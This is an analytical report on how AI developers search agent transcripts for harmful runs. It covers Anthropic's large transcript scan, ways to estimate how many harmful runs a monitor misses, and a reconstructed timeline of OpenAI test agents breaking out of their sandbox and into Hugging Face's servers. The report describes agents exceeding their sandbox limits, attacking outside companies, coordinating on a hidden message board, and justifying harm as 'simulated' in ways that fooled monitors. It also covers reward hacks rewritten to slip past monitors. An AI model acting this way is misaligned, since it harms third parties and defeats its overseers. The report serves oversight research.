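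One likely weakness was how Anthropic chose the runs. In September it described the 141,006 as runs in which it had believed that Claude could have reached the internet. But the incidents happened because Anthropic and Irregular were wrong about which machines had a connection. The January run took place in an Irregular environment, and Claude left that environment by the same route that the research model later used. A complete list of runs in Irregular's environments would have included the January run, regardless of what anyone believed about the network.

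Agentic search adds to this risk. A program that works through a list can report how many items it has processed and how many remain, but an agent that chooses where to look may never open a folder and still report accurately on the folders it did open. Anthropic has not explained why the agent missed this set. The general safeguard is to count the runs independently, for instance from billing records or the partner's own list, and to account for every run that appears on only one list. Assembling the files for METR seems to have accidentally provided part of this check.

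### A cheap filter and a careful reader

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. Anthropic says these included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. It says they also included training environments, the logs of subagents (helpers started by other agents), and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

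The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Internet standards reserve some IP addresses for private networks, including those that begin with 10 or 192.168, so a program can distinguish local machines from public ones without analyzing what the agent was doing. This stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. Claude reviewed these in the second stage and found the four known incidents again. Anthropic found no other case of "similar or worse severity".

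Anthropic already knew about all four incidents before the wide scan, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that the scan had been needed to find them. The scan provided evidence about whether there were more.

The filter made a search of this size affordable. Anthropic has not published the cost, but at the earlier estimate of 1.2 cents to read a short run once, reading 9.2 million transcripts would cost about $110,000, and reading all 481 million about $5.8 million. If every transcript had 500,000 tokens, at $1 per million tokens, the totals would be $4.6 million and $240 million. The true costs depend on the lengths of the transcripts, which probably vary a great deal.

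Filtering on internet access also makes sense because an agent in a test environment can hardly break into an outside company's systems without connecting to them. A filter that detected every connection would therefore discard almost no such cases. Attack commands and openly malicious reasoning would have been much poorer signals in cybersecurity tests.

A fixed rule also matches regardless of how Claude explains its actions. For example, a program that looks for public addresses flags one even if Claude writes that it belongs to a simulation.

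Anthropic could test a filter for internet access far more easily than a search for harm. Harmful runs are too rare to supply many test cases, but some evaluations allow internet access on purpose, so runs with it are easier to find. If the filter flagged all of 300 runs whose network records confirm an outside connection, then by the rule of three it would probably miss no more than about 1% of such runs. This result would apply only to similar kinds of connection. Anthropic has not reported such a test.

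### How much the clean result shows

Finding all four incidents again is weak evidence of high recall. A scan with only a 47% chance of catching each such incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time. The seven runs in these incidents can't be counted as seven separate tests, because four of them attacked the same company in much the same way.

The four incidents also resemble each other too closely to represent harmful runs in general. All came from cybersecurity tests by one partner, and in all of them Claude worked alone and reached the open internet. A filter that flagged one would probably flag the others. Anthropic had studied these transcripts before it ran the wide scan, so it knew what such cases looked like. The July search missed the January incident, which was a harder test because nobody knew about it.

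About 472 million transcripts did not pass the filter, so they were not examined in the second stage. The filter could cause the same kind of inclusion error that had hidden the January run. If an agent encoded an address, as some of OpenAI's coding agents did with their commands, or ran a script that fetched the address from elsewhere, the transcript might contain nothing for the filter to match.

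The 1.9% share of flagged transcripts seems low if the filter matched every mention of a web address, since long coding sessions often contain addresses in documentation or installation commands, even when the agent has no internet connection. Perhaps most of the transcripts were short and had little to do with the web, or perhaps the filter required stronger signs. Stricter rules would have left Claude fewer transcripts to read, but they would also have made the filter more likely to discard a harmful one. Outsiders can't judge this without seeing the rules.

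Much harm doesn't involve the internet. The agent that deleted computing jobs inside Anthropic could have done so without leaving a public address in its transcript. The filter would also have missed the hypothetical payments agent, unless the customer database had a public address. A transcript of the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged through the package store might have shown only internal addresses. The scan's result therefore applies to break-ins over the internet and provides little evidence about sabotage, deception or damage inside the company.

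For the 9.2 million transcripts that passed the first stage, the remaining risk is that the second-stage reader mistook a real system for a simulated one. Two of the agents had themselves misjudged whether a system was real. The systems are often simulated, since Anthropic's training environments include mock websites, and Mythos 5 sometimes excused reckless behaviour there by saying, correctly, that nothing was real. A reader who rightly accepted that excuse for a mock website could also accept it when an agent had broken into a real system.

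One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that hiding the agent's explanations from the reader could reduce this risk, because the reader may then recognise real targets more often. Researchers gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the PyPI run, one at a time and without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run itself, Mythos 5's reasoning clearly treated what it saw as real in only 1% of its actions. For the research model, during the stretch in which it debated whether its target was real, the figures were 66% and 31%. Anthropic has not said which parts of each transcript the second-stage Claude received, but it found that the agent's reasoning could mislead one of its other monitors.

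Anthropic also hasn't published how many transcripts Claude flagged or how many of the flagged transcripts were read by people. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 9.2 million, reviewers would have had 9,200 extra transcripts to check, which would take more than 1,500 hours at ten minutes each. They might have shortened the list with a stricter prompt or another filter, but either could discard a real case.

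Anthropic warns that it could not check by hand all the outputs of the language models it used as graders in its analysis of the incidents. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates from a single grader. The finding that there were no further cases is an absolute result, so it depends on whether the second-stage reader had the right standard for a serious case.

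That standard requires judging severity. In July, Anthropic said the Opus 4.7 break-in had the most serious impact. In September, it was most concerned about Mythos 5, because of how the model had reasoned and how far it had gone. It considered the January incident the least worrying, largely because Claude had tried to give up, although Claude had still taken over a stranger's machine. Reviewers who ranked cases by damage could disagree with those who ranked them by the model's conduct about which new cases were similarly severe.

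Less serious cases exist. In August, Anthropic described a separate scan of recent internal tests on unreleased models, in which it found that models had exploited several faults in the isolation of their environments. None of these cases compromised outside systems. Similar cases, or ones like the improper actions on real websites that Anthropic reported in October, could have been among the 481 million transcripts without contradicting the published result. A count of all unauthorised contact with outside systems, sorted by what the agent did, would have let readers apply their own threshold of seriousness.

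A second search based on a different sign would test the first better than finding the same four incidents again. It could look for runs in which the target was unreachable or the task had no solution. In two of the incidents Claude had lost contact with its target, and in a third it had spent some 1,800 actions failing to get the flag. Agents with an impossible task often look for other ways to finish it, which is why Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every exercise has a solution. Any serious case that this search found and the internet filter had discarded would show a gap in the first search.

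### Evidence from outside the company

Outsiders could also, in principle, use public traces to find an incident whose transcript was missing from a company's search. *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter (Hakan, 2026), describes an online group that looks for traces of AI agents on the open web. Anthropic's disclosure had not named the malicious package, but a member of the group identified it as mlflow-ui, apparently within weeks, and Hakan confirmed this. However, a break-in at a private company usually leaves no public trace, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed theirs.

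Other organisations also hold transcripts of Claude's actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests. That is two more runs than Anthropic found among 481 million transcripts. The comparison shows how much a search's findings depend on whose tests it covers. It doesn't measure the quality of Anthropic's search, whose published results leave out the institute's incident.

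After the summer's disclosures, METR searched its own tests and reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). It did not say how many runs it scanned or how, so readers cannot work out how many cases the scan might have missed.

METR is also the outside body best placed to check Anthropic's search. By September 9 the two had signed an agreement for an independent investigation of the four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. It initially lasts eight weeks, and the two can agree to extend it. With that access, METR could check both the list of transcripts and how they were read, but Anthropic has described the investigation as covering the incidents and has not promised an audit of the wide scan.

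As of December 5, 2026, METR had published no findings from this investigation, and its other recent work on Anthropic is not a substitute. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the company's August risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

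## How false-negative rates are estimated

A company can find a monitor's precision by reading the trajectories that the monitor flags. This can't show how many harmful trajectories the monitor missed, because those are among the much larger number that were not flagged and that nobody reads.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an economics study in which researchers had a classifier label job postings as remote or not. They drew 1,000 postings at random and read the 26 it had labelled remote. Nine of these were not remote, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.9%. They did not read the other 974, so they could not tell how many remote jobs the classifier had missed. Others who reanalysed the data assumed that the miss rate equalled the false-positive rate, and doubled that rate as a check. Such a guess can be far off. In data from LinkedIn, correcting the misses removed all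 of the bias in the results, while correcting the false positives removed none.

To estimate a monitor's false-negative rate, evaluators collect harmful cases independently of the monitor and count how many it missed. Testers can write these cases, reviewers can look for them in a random sample of the logs, a second detector can flag them, or an employee can notice them. The estimate applies only to the kinds of harm that the chosen method covers.

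### Planted attacks

Synthetic attack transcripts are convenient because testers know the right answer for each one and can make as many as they need. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* gives results for the supervisor that read its employees' Claude Code sessions at the time. The supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic trajectories with subtle attacks, all 37 simpler ones from the UK's AI Security Institute, and 98% of 46 from another group of researchers. It also caught all five real sessions that staff had edited to contain an attack. Some of these attacks were probably easier to spot than those the supervisor was meant to catch, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the institute's 37 trajectories and the supervisor monitored newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6.

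For its April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested the prompt-and-completion monitor on a wider range of material, before and after letting the monitor write out its reasoning.

| Test material | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Attacks that people wrote in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
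| Internal transcripts with reckless behaviour or a security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| A larger set that includes all of the above, after 400,000 tokens of harmless text | 77% | 87% |
| Medium-effort attack strategies from a METR tester | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| The METR tester's best strategy | about 0% | about 0% |

The same monitor catches every instance of some attacks and none of others, so it has no single recall. An average over the table would mostly reflect how many attacks of each kind the testers included. The METR tester spent three weeks attacking the pipeline and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

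The seven internal transcripts matter most to someone searching a real log. The monitor caught five of them after the change, down from six, while its recall on synthetic transcripts rose to 100%. A difference of one transcript is too small to show that the change made the monitor worse on real cases. Catching five out of seven is compatible with a recall from 29% to 96%.

The estimated false-negative rate also depends on how hard the testers try to evade the monitor. Anthropic took reward hacks (ways of earning a reward without doing the task properly) that its training monitor reliably detected, and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less noticeable. After one attempt, the monitor still detected all of them often enough to rate them as severe. When Mythos Preview could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level, which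 would put the monitor's recall on these hacks at about 60%. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor.

Anthropic also tests its monitoring with whole models that it trains to misbehave. One of them put bugs in code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's pre-release audit found nothing wrong with this model, but its monitoring detected the harmful behaviour. Such a model produces its own transcripts, so testers don't have to imagine what an attack would look like, although they still choose which misbehaviour to train.

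### Losses between the flag and the reader

GovAI's main objection to Anthropic's reporting is that it leaves out how many planted attacks reach a person. The difference can be large because the losses multiply:

end-to-end recall = coverage × first-stage recall × filter recall × reviewer recall

Here is the calculation for 1,000 harmful trajectories, with invented rates:

| Stage | Share that gets through | Harmful trajectories left |
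|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the trajectory | 80% | 800 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 720 |
| The filter keeps the flag | 80% | 576 |
| The reviewer recognises the harm | 90% | 518 |

Each stage loses at most a fifth of the harmful trajectories it receives, but the company misses 48% of them overall. If it published only the monitor's 90% detection rate, readers would expect a miss rate of 10%.

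GovAI asks companies to publish the figures that would fill in this table, but outsiders still lack most of them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how often its reviewers recognise a planted attack. Assuming 90% would be unwise, because the people who approved commands one by one in Anthropic's trial of auto mode caught 13.6% of the planted dangers.

Anthropic has tested its filter once, by putting the five attacks from the internal exercise into a day of real traffic. Four of them remained after the second stage. With so few cases, the filter's recall could be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. If the other rates in the table are correct, end-to-end recall could be between 18% and 64%. Anthropic did not run this test on the filter for its completion-only monitor, and it regularly changes its filters without measuring the effect on recall.

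Multiplying the stages' catch rates is correct only if each rate describes the cases that reach that stage. Suppose two stages each catch 80% of planted attacks in separate tests, which suggests they catch 64% together. If half the attacks are so obvious that both stages always catch them, each stage must catch 60% of the subtle ones. If the stages miss subtle attacks independently, together they catch 36% of those and 68% of all attacks, so the product is too low. The product is too high if the second stage tends to discard the attacks that the monitor is good at catching. This happened in Anthropic's pipeline with two mass deletions of computing jobs, which the monitor flagged and the second stage dropped.

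Sending planted attacks through the whole pipeline avoids having to multiply the recall estimates for each stage. About 60 attacks would be enough to measure a recall near 80% to within ten percentage points. But about 48 of them would reach the researchers, who read about 50 trajectories a week. The company would have to spread the test over months or give up a week of real review.

### Random audits of the unflagged pile

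Planted attacks can reveal only the failures that testers think of, but reading a random sample of unflagged trajectories can also reveal others. Lawyers use the same kind of check, called an elusion test, when software sorts documents for a lawsuit. They read a random sample of the documents that the software set aside as irrelevant, and the share that are relevant is the elusion rate.

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 trajectories and flags 1,000, and reviewers find that 8 of the flagged ones are harmful. The reviewers then read a random 990 of the other 99,000, which takes 165 hours at ten minutes each, and find one more harmful trajectory. They have read 1% of the unflagged trajectories, so the best estimate is that the monitor missed about 100 harmful ones. Its recall would be 8 out of 108, or about 7%.

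The 95% range for the number missed is roughly 3 to 560. If the pile held only three harmful trajectories, a sample of this size would include at least one of them 3% of the time, so a smaller number is implausible. If it held 560, the sample would contain at most one about 2.5% of the time. The monitor's recall could therefore be from about 1% to 73%.

Even if the reviewers had found no harmful trajectories in their sample, the pile could still have held as many as 300 by the rule of three, and recall could have been as low as 3%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, they would have to rule out three or more misses. That would require finding no harmful trajectories in a sample of about 62,500, or 63% of the pile.

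The elusion rate in this example is one in 990, or 0.1%. A rate this low is evidence of a good monitor only if the monitor has found far more cases than it could have missed. That isn't true when harm is rare, though a company could still cite the rate as evidence. It can be true in a lawsuit. If document-review software found 8,000 relevant documents and set aside 99,000 others, the same elusion rate would mean about 100 misses and a recall of 99%.

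Reviewers can find more of the harmful trajectories a monitor missed by drawing more of the sample from those that scored just below the threshold, as long as they weight each miss they find by the inverse of its chance of selection. This works if most misses scored close to the threshold. An agent's false explanation may lead the monitor to give a harmful trajectory one of the lowest scores in the log, and such a sample would rarely include it.

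An audit also measures only how often the monitor disagrees with whoever reads the sample. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of ways to detect sabotage and deception in language models, acknowledges this. To show that no more than 5% of the labels in each family of their data were wrong, the researchers had Claude Fable 5 read a fresh random sample from each family. They claim only that Fable would disagree with at most 5% of the labels if it read every row. One family failed the test because Fable found 5 wrong labels among 299, one more than allowed. The estimated share of wrong labels overall was 0.74%. A few hundred rows per family can support a limit of 5%, but a limit of one in 23,500 would require about 70,000 rows with no errors.

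Anthropic has done a smaller audit of its training monitors and automated graders. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't use the models' scores. They did not see many important misses. Fifty hours would cover about 300 transcripts at ten minutes each, which is enough to notice a common failure but not a rare one.

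### Estimates from two detectors

Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works with two detectors that search one log. Suppose detector A finds 20 harmful trajectories, detector B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. B has found half of A's cases. If B is equally good at finding the rest, its 15 cases are half of the total, so the log contains about 30:

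N ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Detectors A and B together found 25 different cases and both missed about five others, for a total of about 30. A's recall is about 67% and B's is 50%. With so few cases, chance alone means the total could be anywhere from roughly 25 to 36.

The calculation assumes that the detectors err independently. Suppose the log really contains 60 harmful trajectories, but neither detector flags 30 of them because the agent explains convincingly that everything is simulated. The detectors still find 20 and 15 of the other 30, with 10 in common, so the estimate is still 30, and the counts give no sign that it is half the true number. When the same cases are easy for both detectors, their findings also overlap more than they would if the errors were independent. The estimate is then too low, because the overlap is in the denominator.

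Anthropic's pair of monitors would therefore be a bad choice for this calculation, because both ran on the same model in April and one reads everything that the other flags. A better pair would be a language model that reads transcripts and a program that checks network records. But if one detector finds mostly data theft and the other mostly deception, they will overlap less than independent detectors would, and the estimate will be too high.

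People also have to confirm every case before counting it, because a false alarm that only one detector raises increases that detector's total without adding to the overlap. When a log contains very few harmful runs, a single case can change the estimate a lot. For example, if one detector finds four harmful runs and another finds three, the estimate is 12 if they have one run in common, six if they have two, and four if they have three.

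### Comparison with employees' reports

OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged everything its staff had flagged, which amounts to a two-detector estimate with the staff as one detector. If employees had reported 20 cases, for instance, and the monitor had caught them all, its estimated recall would be 100%, and by the rule of three it would probably miss no more than 15% of such cases. As GovAI objects, outsiders learn little from this if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour.

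Employee reports probably contain too few cases of quiet harm by a familiar model, which is where a monitor would be most useful. In February, Anthropic reported that when its staff reviewed commands before they ran, even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task seemed to get past them. It thought this was likely because people rarely find anything malicious and so become less careful. Most of its users also approved code changes and simple commands automatically. Staff were especially likely to report problems in the first few days with a new model.

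A mismatch is more informative, since each case that employees report and the monitor missed shows a real gap. The seven internal transcripts in Anthropic's April tests partly provide this comparison, because people or other systems had often flagged such cases independently of the pipeline. The monitor missed two of the seven. Anthropic's cases may have been harder than OpenAI's, so the two companies' results don't show that OpenAI has the better monitor.

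### Replays of real incidents

After the break-ins it found in July, Anthropic ran several of its monitors over the transcripts of the first three incidents. The offline monitor in this test was a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 with a second-stage filter.

| Incident | Offline monitor | Actions that auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% without the agent's reasoning | 66% |
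| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with a similar name | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | 55% |
| Research model breaks into another company's system | Flagged the incident, probably only because the agent put the harm into words | 7% |

The monitor treated as true Mythos 5's claim that its surroundings were simulated. Its 1% flag rate for the most serious of the three incidents was no higher than for everyday work, since an earlier version of the monitor flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic in April. At that rate, a run of 1,300 actions would collect about 13 flags, and a filter that removes 95% of flags would leave less than one of them on average.

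The difference matters even more when a monitor reads only a sample. If it read a random 0.2% of the actions in such a run and flagged half of what it read, it would have about a 73% chance of raising at least one flag. If it flagged 1% of what it read, the chance would be under 3%.

With the research model, the reasoning had the opposite effect. The model eventually noticed that it had harmed a real company and wrote this down. When the monitor judged only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged none of the runs. Anthropic suggests it may be hard to tell from the transcript alone that a run did harm.

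Auto mode can change what the agent does next, so Anthropic reran the agents from some of the points where it would have refused an action. Mythos 5 often tried a simple variation and was refused again. Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack and returned to gathering information. The research model rarely continued after a refusal, but auto mode refused so few of its actions that it might not have prevented the harm. That model's run looked much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and auto mode's monitor is instructed not to block the intended work in such exercises. Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have caught two of the three incidents.

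The classifiers that block cyberattacks by users of Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three. This shows little about how well they can find harmful runs among cybersecurity tests. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe an attack exercise, and they would presumably flag most harmless runs with the same kind of instructions. When Anthropic scored only the agents' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many from before the agent had reached the internet. Anthropic uses neither these classifiers nor auto mode in its cybersecurity tests because they would raise too many flags.

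Anthropic also reports that its new blocking monitors for test environments reliably catch this behaviour. It built them after the incidents, so this result is not an independent estimate of their recall. The same will be true of an additional offline classifier that Anthropic now runs, because its instructions target incidents like these.

Replays use real harm by real agents, which no synthetic transcript can fully match. But three incidents from one partner's tests are a very small sample, and replays can only include incidents that somebody has already found. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so other developers can try their own monitors on it, but it will become a weaker test as people adjust their monitors to pass it.

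### Whether monitors should see the chain of thought

Always hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor would have helped with Mythos 5 but would probably have caused the monitor to miss the research model's incident, and always showing it would have had the opposite effects. The monitor flagged many of Opus 4.7's actions with the reasoning included. That model had written that its target was a real company, so its reasoning gave the monitor no grounds to treat the actions as harmless.

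Tests with planted side tasks suggest that an agent's reasoning helps a monitor catch them a little more often on average. In Anthropic's April results, the monitor caught 97% of these attempts when the agent had reasoned at length and 94% when it had not. However, testers had told these agents to pursue a secret task, and such agents often mention the task in their reasoning. Mythos 5 had no secret instruction and instead wrote down reasons why a harmful action was acceptable. Planted attacks in which agents plan openly would not test how a monitor handles such reasons.

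The three replays support scoring each run twice, with and without the agent's reasoning, and passing it on if either score is high. This would have flagged all three incidents, but it doubles the amount of reading. If each version wrongly flags 1% of harmless activity, the two together could flag up to 2%. A large gap between the scores could also be a useful signal, because it would show reviewers where the agent's explanation had changed the result. Anthropic has not published a test of this design, and it may do worse on new incidents because it was chosen to fit these three.

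### When reviewers disagree about what is harmful

All of these estimates depend on which trajectories the reviewers count as harmful. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI programs that write notes on medical consultations, the share of notes flagged for errors went from 28% to 97% when the researchers changed only the standard of review. Suppose the reviewers in the audit of 990 unflagged trajectories had found one clear case of harm and three cases they disagreed about. They would estimate 100 misses under a strict definition of harm and 400 under a broad one.

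Published recall figures already depend on what the developer counts as a miss. Anthropic's completion-only monitor flagged 72% of synthetic reasoning samples that were meant to look misaligned. In some of the samples it missed, the agent considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Anthropic would like the monitor to catch the clearer examples of this, but another developer might decide that these agents had done nothing wrong and report a higher recall for the same monitor. Similarly, the two mass deletions of computing jobs count as misses if the pipeline is meant to find every clear violation of a user's wishes, but not if it is meant to find paths to catastrophe.

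The hardest test cases for a monitor are also the most ambiguous. Suppose the invented payments agent had written that the live password was off limits but nobody would check. Any reviewer would call its use of the password deliberate. If a tester removes that sentence to make the run harder to detect, the remaining transcript could equally show an honest mistake. If the monitor doesn't flag it, the tester can't easily tell whether the monitor missed a deliberate violation or the transcript no longer shows one.

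Reviewers can keep doubtful cases separate. The judge in *Telling FIBS* could answer "ambiguous" or "unverifiable" instead of choosing between true and false. A company that did the same could publish one miss rate for clear cases and another that included doubtful ones. It could also define harm by outcome, so that deleting 212 customer records counts as harm whatever the agent intended. This makes labels more consistent for accidents and completed attacks, but a failed attempt may leave no damage to count.

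## The time between an agent's action and its discovery by people

A monitor can find a harmful episode too late to help anyone. Recall doesn't reflect this delay, so a break-in that a company discovers after seven months counts the same as one it discovers after seven minutes.

Discovery latency is the time from an agent's action until a responsible person learns of it and understands it. It is the sum of four delays, and a fifth follows before anyone responds. Suppose the invented payments agent deletes the 212 customer records at 02:00 on a Saturday, and the company's monitor checks each day's runs at midnight.

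| Delay | What happens | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Action to record | The software logs the command and its result | 1 second |
| Record to automated reading | The monitor reads the run at midnight and flags it | 22 hours |
| Flag to human reading | A reviewer opens the flag on Monday at 10:00 | 34 hours |
| Human reading to understanding | The reviewer assumes it was a test database, until the engineer corrects this on Thursday at 10:00 | 72 hours |
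| Understanding to response | The company restores the records from a backup | 4 hours |

The discovery latency is 128 hours. A monitor that read every run immediately would not shorten it, because the reviewer would still open the flag on Monday morning.

Any of these delays can last forever. If the software logs nothing, or the sampler never selects the run, people find out only if they notice the damage, as they did with the deleted computing jobs at Anthropic.

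### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident by date

The attack on Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI ran its agents in isolated containers without internet access, but let them install software from a package store that it hosted. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

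The dates below are in UTC and come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | One left a note in the package store asking for a missing file, and others found such notes and added their own | |
| May 26 | Used a flaw in the store to reach the internet | Around this date, one OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
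| June 26 | Made themselves administrators of the store | |
| June 27 | Scanned the research network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the store offline and rebuilt it |
| July 7–8 | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
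| July 10 | Found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials | |
| July 11–12 | Broke into Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level access | |
| July 13 | Broke into the rebuilt package store | Hugging Face cut off the intruders |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 | Took over a cluster of OpenAI's research machines | An alert at 12:03 led staff to begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
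| July 20 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and informed the company |
| July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

The sighting in May and the decision in June were a month apart, although the summary of Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) combines them. By June 27, OpenAI's responders knew that agents in the test were using the package store as a message board and a route into the network. The leaders of the July 5 response did not know this, or did not understand its importance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

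OpenAI treated the July 5 break-in mainly as a software vulnerability. It removed a shared password, blocked the vulnerable parts of the store and told the store's developer about the flaw. Rebuilding the store also erased the message board, but the agents still had their reason for creating it. The earliest run METR examined from after the restart began around 21:00 on July 7, and an agent had reached a public website by 00:06 on July 8. Agents then rebuilt the message board by writing messages in folder names instead of files.

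The attack moved quickly. At 04:38 on July 11, a Hugging Face server opened a malicious dataset and returned its settings, including credentials. At 16:07, an agent ran its first command on one of the company's servers. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

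### Who noticed first

OpenAI's staff were the first to see the behaviour that led to the attack, but Hugging Face was the first to detect the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that a connection between several alerts revealed the intrusion. About 58 hours passed between the first leak of credentials and the agents' last recorded action, which came after the security team had cut the agents' network access.

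Hugging Face also missed earlier warnings. Several of its security systems raised alerts during the attack, but nobody ranked them high enough to work out what was happening, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, by the security company Kaspersky, says automatic defences blocked many of the attempts over several days without anyone reacting. The break-in also happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

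OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the attack on Hugging Face. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. An alert two days later concerned a separate attack, in which agents were misusing credentials inside OpenAI's research systems. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account.

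Both companies therefore had evidence of the connection in their records, but neither recognised it until they compared findings. Hugging Face had not traced the attack to OpenAI, and OpenAI had not yet found the attack in its agents' transcripts.

### Seeing a signal and understanding it

People at OpenAI saw the forbidden communication about two weeks after the first message. The company took another eight weeks, until July 20, to learn what it had led to. The June 27 alert was also prompt, coming one day after agents had made themselves administrators. Responders discovered that break-in eight days later, after the package store had failed.

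The longest delay was therefore between people seeing a signal and understanding it, if one counts from the behaviour that made the attack possible. For the break-in at Hugging Face alone, which began on July 11, the longest delay came before the alert. OpenAI received no alert that led it to the break-in for eight days, then needed about one day to work out what had happened. Its chain-of-thought monitors could have shortened those eight days, but OpenAI had not been running them on these tests.

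The earlier signals probably led to so little for several reasons. A network scan looks less alarming when it comes from a test of hacking ability. Responders correctly traced the alert to ExploitGym, but agents could be taking that test and attacking real systems at the same time. The relevant knowledge was also spread across several teams, and OpenAI had no clear rules for escalating misbehaviour by its own models. June 27 was a Saturday, when fewer people are usually at work.

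Pressure to finish the tests may have contributed. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* investigation reporting that two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the attack to say the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The reporters saw messages, but the employees spoke anonymously, and their warning was about a gap in monitoring rather than any particular action by an agent.

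OpenAI's technical report of August 26 says that some of the missed signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying article says they "should have".

Stopping the test on June 27 might only have delayed the attack. OpenAI took the package store offline on July 5, and agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart. An earlier stop would have prevented the attack only if the company had used the time to learn why its agents were cooperating and to close every route out.

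### What the reconstruction took

Finding out what the agents had done was a large research project. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between July 29 and August 16. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. METR used these to count about 1,200 agents on the board, 700 in the attack and more than 70,000 messages and files.

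Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged five million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours per transcript and 325,000 hours for all of them. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided for free. That is about $300 per transcript, compared with the earlier estimate of 1.2 cents for reading a short run once. At $300 a run, studying Anthropic's whole July log would cost more than $42 million, so an investigation this thorough is practical only after a cheaper search has found the relevant runs.

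The AI agents that did the analysis were often unreliable. They wrote well over a thousand pages, and people could check only part of them. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies, but was not confident that it would have detected them.

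Collecting the right transcripts took several attempts. OpenAI first provided about 285, which it found by searching for signs of the break-in. It later searched for the message board's address and added an overlapping set of 1,196. To check the collection, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The check worked because the agents had left their messages in one place, which gave the investigators an independent record to compare against. A similar check would have helped Anthropic in July.

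A record made within seconds of an action can still be hard to use weeks later. The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and tested their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Some transcripts also lacked short stretches of activity because a container had reset.

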